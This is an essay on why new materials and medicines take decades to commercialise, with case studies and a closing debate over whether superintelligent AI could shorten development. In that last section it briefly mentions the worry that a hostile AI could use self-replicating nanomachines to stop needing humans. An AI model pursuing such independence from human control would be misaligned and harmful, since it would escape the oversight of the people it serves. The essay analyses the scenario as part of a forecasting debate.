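People who work on materials often say that a new material takes about 20 years to reach the market. Thomas Eagar, a metallurgist at MIT, helped popularize the figure with a 1995 magazine article, *Bringing New Materials to Market*. He counted from first discovery to large-scale production and gave nine examples, the oldest from the mid-nineteenth century. Because he chose the examples, they can show that 20-year waits happen, but not that they are typical.

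Later documents mostly repeat the number. The National Academies' *Setting the Scene* gives 15 to 20 years for a material to go from invention to wide adoption, compared with two to five for a consumer product. The Materials Genome Initiative aimed to halve a timeline it put at 20 years. Yet NIST's *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016) reported that there was still no consistent way to measure this time.

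Whether carbon nanotubes fit the rule depends on the starting date. Sumio Iijima's 1991 paper set off most of the research, and by 2011, 20 years later, the world's factories could make about 4,600 tonnes a year. Counting from 1952, when a Soviet journal published a description of nanotubes, the wait was 59 years. The American Ceramic Society points out that in 1952 microscopes were rudimentary at best, and that the manufacturing process and the uses probably did not exist.

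*Materials Development and Commercialization Process*, a National Research Council study from the late 1990s, also supports the idea that new materials are slow, but its main figures measure how long they took to replace older ones in the market. The figures come from a 1971 analysis of 17 substitutions, such as synthetic rubber for natural rubber, and give the time the new material took to go from 10% to 90% of the market. The times range from eight years for detergent replacing soap in Japan to 59 for rubber, with a median of 26. A material that has reached 10% of the market has already been made and sold for a while, so few of those years can have gone into working out what to make.

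The study's estimates for earlier stages are less precise. Developing a concept takes three to ten years, and getting from a laboratory process to a prototype or pilot plant takes anywhere from no time to more than 20 years. Researchers call this last step the "valley of death", partly because many companies and many government officials each expect the other side to pay for the pilot plant.

### Plastics, medicines and some fast cases

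Musso (2005), in *Beating the System*, recorded reasons for delay as well as dates. Working mostly from the trade magazine *Modern Plastics*, he studied the 34 largest uses of seven common plastics in 1998 and found that the plastic had been on sale for an average of 8.5 years before anyone used it that way.

| Obstacles the magazine reported | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 years |
| Other companies, such as moulders and bottlers, had to change how they worked | 4.75 years |
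| The same, and the plastic needed better chemistry or a new way to process it | 16 years |

The evidence gives little support to two popular explanations for delay, a lack of ideas and high prices. Someone had suggested 28 of the 34 uses early in the plastic's commercial life, and about four-fifths of the plastics cost at least as much as the material they replaced when they entered their new use.

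The 16-year average comes from nine of the 34 uses, all of them for polystyrene and PVC, which were both first sold in 1938. Uses of the other five plastics, which came later, took less than six years on average. The Second World War and the industry's youth probably explain part of that gap. Musso left out plastics that failed and measured from the first sale, so his results can't confirm or refute the 20-year figure.

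In medicine the usual figure is a median of 24 years, from a 2008 paper by Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues. They chose 32 treatments, each backed by a study with at least 1,000 citations, and measured the time from the treatment's first description to that study, not to the drug going on sale. Morris and colleagues list the spread as 14 to 44 years. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post about the paper, objects that counting citations favours common diseases and misses successes such as bone marrow transplants and cancer antibodies.

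If anything, a long lag was a bad sign. The lag was much longer for treatments whose claimed benefits later studies contradicted, such as vitamin E for preventing heart disease. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* also found that a promising technology with no published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later.

Some materials took much less time. Neodymium magnets went into production in 1986, two years after their discovery. A family of aluminium–cerium casting alloys took three years, and the tin–silver–copper solder that replaced lead solder in electronics took 12. In 2014 Apple sold a phone that people could bend with their hands, and a year later it sold one made of a new, stiffer alloy.

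In each case a manufacturer already needed the material. For example, samarium–cobalt magnets had become hard to produce, and new rules in Europe and Japan were forcing lead out of solder. The new solder also needed only small changes to the production line, because it melts only a few degrees hotter. Manufacturers can also save laboratory work. For one lamp phosphor, a short review by the company that would use it cut the candidates from 12 to three. Eagar's slow materials, by contrast, had offered new abilities before any product needed them. Both sets of cases are hand-picked, but the contrast suggests that having an existing customer shortens development by many years.

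### Eight kinds of delay

The delays in the case histories fall into eight kinds.

- *Missing scientific knowledge.* The design depends on something nobody has found out. Luck can sometimes get round this. In 1909 William Coolidge of General Electric made tungsten wire that would bend without breaking, thanks partly to potassium that had leaked from his clay crucibles. Researchers identified the potassium's role only in the 1960s and 1970s.
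- *A connection no one made.* The pieces are all in print or on sale, but nobody has put them together. American carmakers learned about body panels pre-welded from different steels by taking apart a Lexus in 1990, though European and Japanese firms had used them in the 1980s. Within three years American suppliers were making them.
- *No way to synthesise.* Chemists know what they want but can't make it, or can make only traces.
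- *No way to measure.* Researchers can't tell whether they have made the right thing, or whether it works or will last.
- *Failure in use.* The device passes its early tests and then breaks down.
- *Scale-up.* The laboratory can make a good sample, but a factory can't yet make thousands of them at a reasonable price.
- *Proof of safety to others.* The makers may be satisfied long before regulators and customers are. Certification takes longer as the possible harm grows, from sports equipment up to aircraft, and the National Academies' study warns that it can use up most of a patent's life.
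- *Lack of demand or money.* Eagar, in *The Real Challenge in Materials Engineering*, gives the Moon landing as a project that lacked only resources and commitment, since the basic knowledge existed by 1960. A cure for cancer, by contrast, needed new knowledge.

The table lists the main delays in each case, separated into those before and those after someone had a design that was essentially right.

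| Case | Before the right design | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion battery | Failure in use (lithium needles); missed connection (the new cathode with a lithium-free anode) | Proof of safety; scale-up |
| Iron phosphate battery | Missed connection (a mineral known for decades) | Lack of demand (few electric cars) |
| Sodium-ion battery | Missed connection (hard carbon, already used with lithium) | Lack of demand (affordable lithium) |
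| Solid-state battery | Missing knowledge (how lithium gets through stiff ceramics) | Still waiting: failure in use; scale-up |
| Ammonia synthesis | Missing knowledge (reliable equilibrium figures) | Failure in use (hydrogen in the steel); scale-up |
| Metathesis catalysts | Missing knowledge (the mechanism, then what makes a catalyst robust) | Little |
| Captopril | Missing knowledge (a strong inhibitor of a similar enzyme) | Proof of safety |
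| Saquinavir | Missing knowledge (a newly discovered virus) | Proof of safety |
| Imatinib | Missing knowledge (the cause of the leukaemia) | Proof of safety; lack of money (a rare disease) |
| Molecular motors | No way to synthesise (linked rings); missed connection (the physics of ratchets) | Lack of demand (simpler methods do the job) |
| DNA origami | Missed connection (a virus genome as scaffold) | For drugs: no way to measure (survival in blood); proof of safety |
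| Perovskite solar cell | Missed connection (a known light absorber) | Failure in use; no way to measure (a 25-year life) |

Work on all three drugs had to wait until biologists learned more about the disease or the drug's target. In half the cases, including most of the batteries, much of the early delay came from people making a connection later than they could have. Better design would have helped mainly with that kind of delay, and less with delays caused by missing knowledge.

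### Why the kinds overlap

A single year of delay often has several causes. By the end of the 1960s, Pratt & Whitney had made the first turbine blades cast as a single metal crystal. These can run hotter than ordinary blades because they have no boundaries between crystals where the metal can slip. They reached the commercial market only in 1982. Before then, some blades of a related type failed in a military test, which damaged confidence in the technology and led to five more years of metallurgy. The blades were also expensive because so many castings were faulty. Failure in use, missing knowledge, proof of safety and scale-up all contributed to those dozen years, and there is no fair way to divide the time among them.

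A technology that people expect to be slow can also have trouble raising the money that would speed it up. Musso calculates that an investor who requires a return of just over 20% a year must get back $42 for each dollar after 20 years, but only $2.54 after five.

An early failure can also damage a material's reputation for years. Titanium aluminides weigh about half as much as the nickel alloys used in jet engines and can withstand nearly the same heat. In the 1960s researchers tried to forge them with ordinary equipment, and the metal shattered. Engine designers still considered them hopelessly brittle long after the US Air Force had a more workable version in the mid-1970s. The Air Force group also lost time making parts from powder, until an executive at a titanium company told them in 1975 that the industry was set up for casting. More than 40 years after work began in 1956, the alloys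 were ready but engine makers had still not adopted them.

Solving one problem may only expose the next. Copper has about 40% less resistance than aluminium, so for 30 years chip designers wanted to use it for wiring. But copper seeps into silicon and ruins the transistors. IBM researchers found a reliable barrier in 1986 and showed copper wiring on a manufacturing line in 1989, but the company announced its copper chips only in 1997. It had switched to a slower type of transistor that used less power, and copper became a lower priority for a time. Finding the barrier in 1966 probably wouldn't have brought copper chips forward by 20 years, because aluminium was good enough until chips became much denser.

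Having a customer already lined up doesn't remove the wait either. The particle physics laboratory CERN pays companies to make equipment that often does not yet exist. Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues (2019), in *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science*, found that these suppliers filed more patents, but only five to eight years after their first order.

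### What faster design could gain

Suppose that a fraction *f* of a project's time is design-limited, and that better design makes this part go *k* times faster. A project that took *T* years now takes (1 − *f*)*T* + *fT*/*k*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up:

1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*]

If design takes up a fraction *f* of a project's total time, reducing design time to zero speeds up the project by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *f*). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors help when part of a program has to run in sequence.

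The lithium-ion battery took about 13 years to get from the 1972 concept to Akira Yoshino's 1985 design, and six more to reach the shops. If all 13 years were design-limited, *f* is 13/19, or 0.68. Designing ten times faster would cut the 13 years to 1.3 and the total to 7.3, a speed-up of 2.6. Most of the possible gain comes from this first tenfold improvement, since designing a hundred times faster would raise the speed-up only to 3.1, and instant design would raise it to 19/6, or about 3.2.

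But some of the 13 years must have gone to experiments no one could have skipped, and some of the last six may have gone to mistakes a better designer would have avoided. The table shows how the maximum speed-up changes.

| Unavoidable experiment in the first 13 years | No avoidable error in the last 6 | 2 years avoidable | 4 years avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| 4 years | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
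| 8 years | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

A reasonable guess is that four years of experiment were unavoidable, since someone had to find a carbon and a solvent that survived repeated charging, and theory probably could not have identified the solvent. The last six years had no obvious long detour. Together, these estimates suggest a maximum speedup of about two. Counting from Michel Armand's 1978 proposal instead gives seven years of design and six of everything else, so even if all seven design years were avoidable, the maximum speedup would be 13/6, or about 2.2.

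Faster design would have helped captopril much less. Its inventors had the idea at a meeting in March 1974, and the drug was approved about seven years later, in April 1981. Designing the molecule took only a year and a half of that. Instant design would have cut the total to 5.5 years, making the whole process 1.3 times faster. If knowing the right dose from the start had also saved a year of trials, the total would have been 4.5 years, or 1.6 times faster.

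Counted from the snake venom result in 1968, the total is 13 years, 7.5 of them before the finished molecule. A perfect designer could have saved only about two of those 7.5 years, because the findings the inventors needed were not all in print until 1973. That would have made the whole process about 1.2 times faster (13/11). The 1968 start makes design look more important if all 7.5 years are treated as avoidable, which gives a maximum speedup of 2.4 times.

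### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that each stage starts when the previous one ends, but BASF developed its ammonia catalyst and reactor side by side. If the catalyst needed two years and the reactor four, the plant would be ready after four years, and having a perfect catalyst on the first day would not make it ready any sooner. Adding the two together would give six years, a third of it spent on the catalyst, and the formula would then predict a speed-up of 1.5.

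Parallel work can also push the speedup past the supposed maximum. If a company had trusted its design enough to build the factory during safety testing, the last six years of the lithium-ion battery's development might have shrunk to four. With instant design as well, the battery would have taken four years instead of 19, making development about 4.8 times faster. But the company would have been taking a large risk. BASF, for example, would have been worse off if it had ordered a hundred of its first reactor tubes before testing any.

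The formula also describes only projects that succeed. If better knowledge of disease raised the share of drugs that get through human trials from one in 13 to two in 13, each successful drug could still take just as long, and the formula would show no speed-up. But the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs.

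## What happened when design tools improved

If choosing the right structure causes most of the delay, better design tools should bring products much sooner. Design tools have improved a great deal since 2008, so we can compare how long the same kind of task took before and after. These natural experiments are rough because money, regulation and laboratory equipment often changed at the same time.

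### Designed enzymes

Chemists often test enzyme design on the Kemp elimination, a reaction in which a base pulls a hydrogen ion off a small molecule and one of the molecule's rings opens. Nobody needs the product, but the reaction is a useful test because no known natural enzyme evolved to carry it out, so designers can't copy one.

The usual measure of an enzyme is its *catalytic efficiency*, *k*cat/*K*M. *k*cat is the number of molecules one enzyme molecule converts per second when the starting material is plentiful, and *K*M is the concentration of starting material at which it works at half that speed. When the starting material is scarce, the number converted per second is the efficiency multiplied by the concentration. The best computed designs had efficiencies of roughly 160 per molar per second in 2008 and 123,000 in 2025. At 10 micromolar, that is an increase from one reaction about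 every ten minutes to slightly more than one a second.

In 2008 David Baker's group in Seattle calculated which arrangement of amino acids would stabilise the reaction's transition state, then searched known proteins for places where it would fit. Eight of the 59 designs the group tested worked, and the best had an efficiency of about 160. *Protein engineering*, a 2026 status report, explains that early methods often misaligned the active site because they sampled too few protein shapes and scored them inaccurately.

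Researchers made up for this with *directed evolution*. They randomly mutated the enzyme's gene, tested many of the resulting enzymes, kept the best and repeated the process. Seven rounds raised one of the 2008 designs to 2,600. A later design, HG3, went from 430 to 230,000 after 17 rounds, according to *Use of an Improved Matching Algorithm to Select Scaffolds for Enzyme Design*.

In 2025 Listov, Vos and colleagues, in *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes*, replaced the evolution with more calculation:

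1. They combined fragments of related natural proteins into thousands of new backbones and used a program to make them more stable.
2. They placed the calculated active site in each backbone, which gave millions of designs, and ranked them.
3. They tested 73 designs. Three worked, and the best had an efficiency of 210.
4. They redesigned the active sites of the best two on a computer and tested 18 variants, each with five to eight changes. The best reached 12,700.
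5. They changed one more amino acid, which brought it to 123,000.

| Enzyme | How it was improved | Efficiency | Reactions per second at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best design of 2008 | Not improved | About 160 | Under 1 |
| HG3 | Not improved | 430 | 0.7 |
| HG3 after evolution | 17 rounds of mutation and testing | 230,000 | 700 |
| Best design of 2025 | 18 computed variants, then one more change | 123,000 | 30 |
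| Median natural enzyme | Natural evolution | About 100,000 | About 10 |

The first batch of 2025 designs was hardly better than the 2008 batch. A smaller share worked (3 of 73, compared with 8 of 59), and the best was only slightly more efficient. The large gain came in the fourth step, when 18 computed variants replaced many rounds of evolution. If a round takes two to four weeks, 17 rounds take 8 to 16 months, so the new method, which took 17 years to develop, probably saves most of a year on a project of this kind.

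In the last step, Listov and colleagues replaced an amino acid that has a flat ring with leucine, which has no ring, and the enzyme became about ten times more efficient. For two decades, designers had put a ringed amino acid next to the reacting molecule because they mistakenly thought it was needed to hold the molecule in place, and Listov and colleagues had also required one. Leucine is one of the 20 standard amino acids, so anyone could have tried it in 2008, although it might have helped less in a poorly aligned active site.

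Listov and colleagues claim only to have shown how to design efficient enzymes for model reactions. Designing enzymes for other reactions also seems to be getting easier. *Atom level enzyme active site scaffolding using RFdiffusion2* reports active enzymes for three different mechanisms after testing fewer than 96 designs for each. But *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding*, from December 2025, still describes designed enzymes as normally starting with low rates and needing screening and directed evolution to become efficient.

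An industrial enzyme also has to work under conditions that the Kemp enzymes have never faced. Teijeiro-Juiz, Brück and Loll (2026), in *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis*, list extreme pH, high temperatures, organic solvents and unnatural starting materials. They add that making a protein more stable can also make it too rigid to work well. The 2025 enzyme tolerates heat well, staying folded up to about 85°C.

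Concentration may be a bigger obstacle. Merck makes the diabetes drug sitagliptin with an enzyme that handles about 200 grams of starting material per litre in a mixture that is half organic solvent. Listov and colleagues tested their enzyme at up to about 1 millimolar, or 0.16 grams per litre. The Merck enzyme began as a computer-assisted redesign of a natural enzyme and then needed 11 rounds of directed evolution.

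### A vaccine sequence in two days

An mRNA vaccine carries the genetic instructions for one of a virus's proteins. The patient's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Once the rest of the technology exists, designing a new vaccine mostly means choosing a sequence. Chinese scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and by 13 January the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had chosen the sequence for their vaccine.

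| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the sequence | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making the first doses and getting permission to test them | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early trials and preparing for phase 3 | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Phase 3 and emergency authorisation | 27 July–18 December | 144 |

Design took two of the 342 days, so doing it instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time. Design was this quick because researchers had already solved the harder design problems for other viruses.

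The coronavirus's spike protein changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and the most useful antibodies recognise the earlier shape. In 2013 NIH scientists locked a protein from another respiratory virus, RSV, into its earlier shape and got a much stronger immune response in animals. In 2017 they and their collaborators reported doing the same to the spike of the MERS coronavirus by replacing two amino acids with proline, which is unusually stiff. In January 2020 they made the same two changes at the matching places in the new coronavirus's spike, a month before anyone published its structure. Like the inventors of captopril, they relied on a well-studied relative of their target.

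The other parts were also ready. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that modifying one of the letters in mRNA stops it from provoking inflammation. Unprotected mRNA breaks down quickly in the body and hardly enters cells, so it also needs a carrier. Chemists spent many years developing fatty particles as carriers, and the FDA approved the first drug that used them in 2018. Moderna had been testing mRNA vaccines in people since late 2015. The vaccine came 15 years after Karikó and Weissman's paper.

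A rival vaccine from the German company CureVac gives some idea of how much the earlier work mattered. It used the same two prolines and similar fatty particles, but left the letters of its mRNA unmodified. In 2021 it prevented 48% of cases, compared with 94% for Moderna's. The comparison is imperfect because CureVac used a much lower dose, partly to limit side effects, and newer variants of the virus were circulating during its trial.

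Even 11 months is very short for the stages after design. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. The US government committed about $2.5 billion to Moderna's vaccine, so the company could prepare each trial before the previous one ended and make doses before it knew whether they worked. The epidemic also sped up phase 3. By late November, 196 of the 30,000 volunteers had fallen ill with COVID-19, 185 of them in the placebo group. With a rarer disease, the trial would have taken much longer to reach that many cases.

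### Drugs designed with AI

Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company used AI to choose the target, a kinase called TNIK, and then to generate molecules that would block it. The developers' own paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that getting from the target to a compound ready for formal preclinical testing took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives the usual time as three to five years.

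The comparison is between one company's showcase project and an industry average. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* also advises caution about the 18 months and a reported cost of $150,000, because both figures come from the industry. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports a similar objection to an earlier AI project, which produced inhibitors of a kinase called DDR1. Critics pointed out that the project's widely quoted timeline left out the time spent developing the model, and that the designers already knew a good deal about what binds to DDR1.

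Suppose the 18 months are right and the usual time is four years. With a year of preclinical testing and the average 10.5 years of trials and review, an ordinary drug would take 15.5 years and an AI-designed one would take 13, making the process about 1.2 times as fast.

Rentosertib's trials have not been unusually fast. The project began in about 2019, and the results of a phase 2a trial (a small, early phase 2 trial) appeared in 2025. In the trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. The trial mainly tested safety, and the rare side effects included liver toxicity. It also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath, which rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to *The Shared Pathological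 Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

The difference between the groups is therefore about 119 millilitres. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* gives the gain over placebo as 98.4 millilitres and describes it as statistically significant. The claim of significance seems too strong for groups of about 18 people. The published 95% confidence intervals run from 11 to 186 millilitres on the highest dose and from −116 to 76 on placebo. Combining them gives a rough interval of −11 to 248 for the difference, which just includes zero. The result is encouraging but needs a larger trial.

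Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has got further. The American company Nimbus found it using Schrödinger's software, which combines physics-based calculation with machine learning, and the Japanese company Takeda bought it for $4 billion. In December 2025 Takeda announced that the drug had worked better than a placebo in two phase 3 trials. After 16 weeks, more than half the patients taking it had at least a 90% improvement, and about 30% had completely clear skin. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-designed drug depends on how much machine learning contributed to its discovery compared with physics-based calculation.

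A quickly designed drug can also fail early. DSP-1181, one of the first AI-designed drugs, entered trials in 2020 for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner said they had found it in under 12 months, but they dropped it after phase 1.

In 2024 a team led by analysts at the Boston Consulting Group counted how such drugs had done overall:

| | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Industry average, 2011–20 |
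|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 28.9% |

The phase 1 result looks like a real improvement, though companies decide for themselves when to move a drug to the next phase. With only ten drugs, the true phase 2 success rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. This pattern would make sense if AI mainly helps chemists find safe, well-absorbed molecules, because phase 2 depends more on whether the drug has the right target. If the phase 1 improvement is real and the later phases stay at the industry average, about 13% of drugs that enter trials will reach the market, up from 7.9%.

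No regulator appears to have approved an AI-designed molecule by October 2026, but AI has helped find a new use for an existing one. In February 2020 the British company BenevolentAI searched its database for drugs that might treat COVID-19 and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis pill. The FDA authorised it for some COVID-19 patients that November. This took only nine months because doctors already knew the drug's dose and side effects, and manufacturers were making it.

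### Predicted crystals and a robotic laboratory

Predicting the properties of a crystal has become much faster. According to *Materials Informatics*, quantum calculations took hours per structure on a supercomputer, while machine-learning models need seconds. Many of these models were trained on the Materials Project, a public database that the US Materials Genome Initiative helped fund.

In November 2023 Google DeepMind published the largest set of predictions so far, made with a model called GNoME. It contained 2.2 million new crystal structures. The company expected 381,000 of them to be stable, meaning that each has a lower energy than any combination of other known compounds with the same atoms. About 48,000 stable crystals had been known before. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which is good evidence that the predictions are often right but reveals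 little about whether the crystals are useful.

In 2022, Anthony Cheetham, Ram Seshadri and colleagues asked whether computation and automated experiments would eventually replace chemical intuition. In 2024, Cheetham and Seshadri reviewed the GNoME list of crystals and found little evidence of compounds that were simultaneously new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained rare radioactive elements such as promethium. Their criticism fits the history of dormant compounds such as titanium niobium oxide, because a longer list of crystals would not have made that oxide's use in batteries easier to notice.

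Predicted crystals still have to be made. On the same day as the GNoME paper, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported results from its A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them and measure the products with X-rays. Software chooses the recipes, partly from published ones, and tries new ones when the first fail. The A-Lab reportedly made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, more than two a day. A chemist working by hand might need days or weeks for each one.

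Robert Palgrave in London, Leslie Schoop at Princeton and their co-workers soon challenged these results, concluding that the A-Lab had not made any new materials. The software had interpreted many of the X-ray patterns poorly. About two-thirds of the compounds also seemed to be known, disordered materials that the software had mistaken for new, ordered ones. Calculations usually give each kind of metal atom its own places in the crystal, but in real crystals similar metals often mix at random over the same places. The A-Lab team defended its work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

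Nobody disputes that the robots mixed, heated and measured samples by themselves for 17 days. The weak step was checking what they had made, which an experienced crystallographer would have done more slowly but probably better. When a laboratory makes two compounds a day but misidentifies most of them, people still have a lot of work to do.

### Whether the 20 years have shrunk

According to *Materials Informatics*, the Materials Genome Initiative achieved its aim of halving the usual 20-year timeline, and the time needed to discover new materials fell from over two decades to under ten years. In *Born-Qualified*, Spurgeon and colleagues say that discovery is now 10 to 100 times faster but that the time from laboratory to market has not fallen in proportion.

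The first claim has very little support. Its only reference is a 2013 commentary by the people who built the Materials Project. Any material started after the initiative began in 2011 had been in development for about two years at most by then, so no paper from 2013 could show that development times had fallen below ten years.

Spurgeon and colleagues give no reference for their claim either. Their article came out of a May 2025 workshop of specialists in autonomous research, and they argue in it for a new programme of such research, so they have a reason to describe the existing approach as incomplete. They do cite one project that found thin-film polymers ten times faster, which supports the lower end of their range for discovery.

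Their explanation of the gap is more convincing than the numbers. The equipment that makes a promising material in the laboratory may have no industrial equivalent. A recipe that is cheap for milligrams can be far too expensive for tonnes, or use up much of the world's supply of an element. The other steps in building a device around a material may also damage it. They want researchers to include these limits in the search from the start, so that autonomous laboratories don't spend time on materials no factory could make.

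The two claims may also be about different things, since one is about discovery and the other about the whole path to market. If discovery takes five of the 20 years, making it 100 times faster cuts the total to just over 15 years. Faster discovery alone could bring the total below ten years only if discovery took more than half of the original 20. In most of the case histories, finding the compound took much less than half the time, although working out how to use it sometimes took longer.

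A better test is to compare two similar products from the same company. The American firm QuesTek used computer models to design two steels for aircraft parts. The first, Ferrium S53, took roughly a decade from the start of design to use in a flying aircraft, and the second, Ferrium M54, took about seven years. Part of the time saved probably came from experience, because QuesTek had already taken one steel through qualification.

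## The dispute over whether greater intelligence would have removed the delays

The argument over AI is about whether systems that were better at science than any person, and thought far faster, could save much more time than the three years QuesTek saved. It mostly concerns *molecular nanotechnology*, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s. He imagined machines a few billionths of a metre across that would build things, including copies of themselves, by moving molecules into chosen positions. Some people who worry about AI think a hostile system could use such machines to stop needing humans. Estimates of how long inventing them would take range from about a year to several decades.

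### What each side expects

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept that fast thinking alone is not enough. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the book's website, they describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding to the store and back. With a car ten times faster than the horse, the trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast. But they think a very capable mind could shorten the remaining hour too, in several ways:

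- It could find the answer in old observations and skip the test.
- It could think of a test that is just as reliable but quicker.
- It could run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel, or combine several tests in one experiment and untangle the results afterwards.
- It could build faster equipment, such as a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug it wants to try.
- It could take its ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever of them is right.

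Engineers already do some of this. Programmers test constantly because changing software is cheap. A space probe is expensive, so its designers take great care to get it right and include equipment they can use for experiments nobody has thought of yet.

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, expects a "vast population of superhuman AI agents" to develop molecular nanotechnology within a year or two, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes a sequence in which AI systems first take over AI research, and their successors then learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data. After that, she thinks, automating physical production mainly requires installing the AI in enough places and making enough robots.

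*The Industrial Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, describes a longer sequence. AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robot factories come next, with the number of robots doubling about once a year at first, and nanotechnology comes last. Some technologies may have to wait for the factories because there would be too little equipment for the experiments before then.

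Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He is "very skeptical" that it could fit 100 years into one, and Lockwood, a computing engineer, shares that skepticism. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes the three obstacles Amodei sees in biology (data, the speed of the physical world and the complexity of living things) and concludes that much faster experiments will be needed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar figure for technology in general, a century of progress in a decade.

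Amodei thinks greater intelligence will make it possible to get around more of these obstacles over time but never remove them completely, and that each further gain will help less. Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that there is no reason AI would stop at roughly the level of the best humans. One argued that AI systems would put far more thought into each bottleneck than our whole civilisation has put into any topic, so it is hard to be confident that none of the bottlenecks can be avoided.

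One critic, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, argues that deduction needs observations suited to the question, often from specially built equipment, and that no amount of intelligence can replace them. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* applies a similar argument to molecular machines. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because the behaviour of every chip on it is already well known. Nobody knows the parts of nanomachines that well, so a superintelligent AI would need good laboratories and a long series of failed prototypes.

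*Contra EY* (the initials are Yudkowsky's) estimates the time at 30 years or more, based on how long earlier inventions took. For example, the Wright brothers took four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. The essay adds that an AI would depend on human labour for most of that time.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus more on what happens after an invention works. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people and organisations take decades to adopt a major technology, and longer where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until owners reorganised production around them.

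Epoch AI, a research institute, complains that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but have given hardly any thought to how difficult particular technologies are. It suggests choosing a technology and estimating how long a given number of AI workers with given abilities would need to develop it. It knows of only one public attempt, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build and that might double in size within weeks.

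Epoch's best example of a successful study of this kind is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space and gunpowder could not. The calculation correctly showed that such a rocket was possible, but no rocket reached space for another 41 years.

Cotra thinks each camp has an explanation for the other's mistake, according to a summary of her interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*. People who expect slow change think others always predict revolutions and are always wrong, while people who expect fast change think the others refuse to take seriously the idea of automating everything. Both could be right about each other, but that wouldn't settle how long it takes to develop a battery or a drug.

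The view that greater intelligence would have removed the delays combines four claims that are worth testing separately. Greater intelligence might have found the designs sooner, replaced the experiments, bypassed the slow steps, or removed institutional delays.

### Finding the design sooner

DNA origami best supports the claim that greater intelligence would have removed the delays. Everything the method needed was available about ten years before Paul Rothemund published it, and habit probably held people back more than price did.

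That figure relies on hindsight, since in 1995 folding a virus genome was one of many untried ideas. But testing it would have cost tens of thousands of dollars at most, so a designer with several such ideas could have tested them all.

Captopril is the hardest case for the claim that greater intelligence would have removed the delays. Its inventors moved so quickly once the necessary findings were published that better design could have saved only a year or two. A much better chemist might not have needed the paper that inspired them, because the structure of the enzyme in that paper had been known since the late 1960s. But nobody had good evidence that blocking ACE would help people until teprotide lowered patients' blood pressure in the early 1970s, and better chemistry could not have supplied that evidence.

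### Replacing the experiments

Captopril is much better evidence that thought can replace experiments. After 2,000 random compounds had failed, a theory of the active site let David Cushman and Miguel Ondetti find the drug with about 60 more. They still had to make and test those 60, and trials in people still took years.

Yudkowsky's favourite example is protein folding. In his reply to *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process*, he recalls people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind that was far from superintelligent, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as well as experiments could. He thinks critics of nanotechnology are making the same mistake.

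AlphaFold's success at predicting protein structures is a reason to doubt claims that a calculation is impossible. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over half a century and stored in one public database. No comparable archive exists for solar panels that have aged outdoors or ceramics that have cracked inside batteries. One participant in the discussion also pointed out that AlphaFold still makes errors, which would add up in a machine with many parts.

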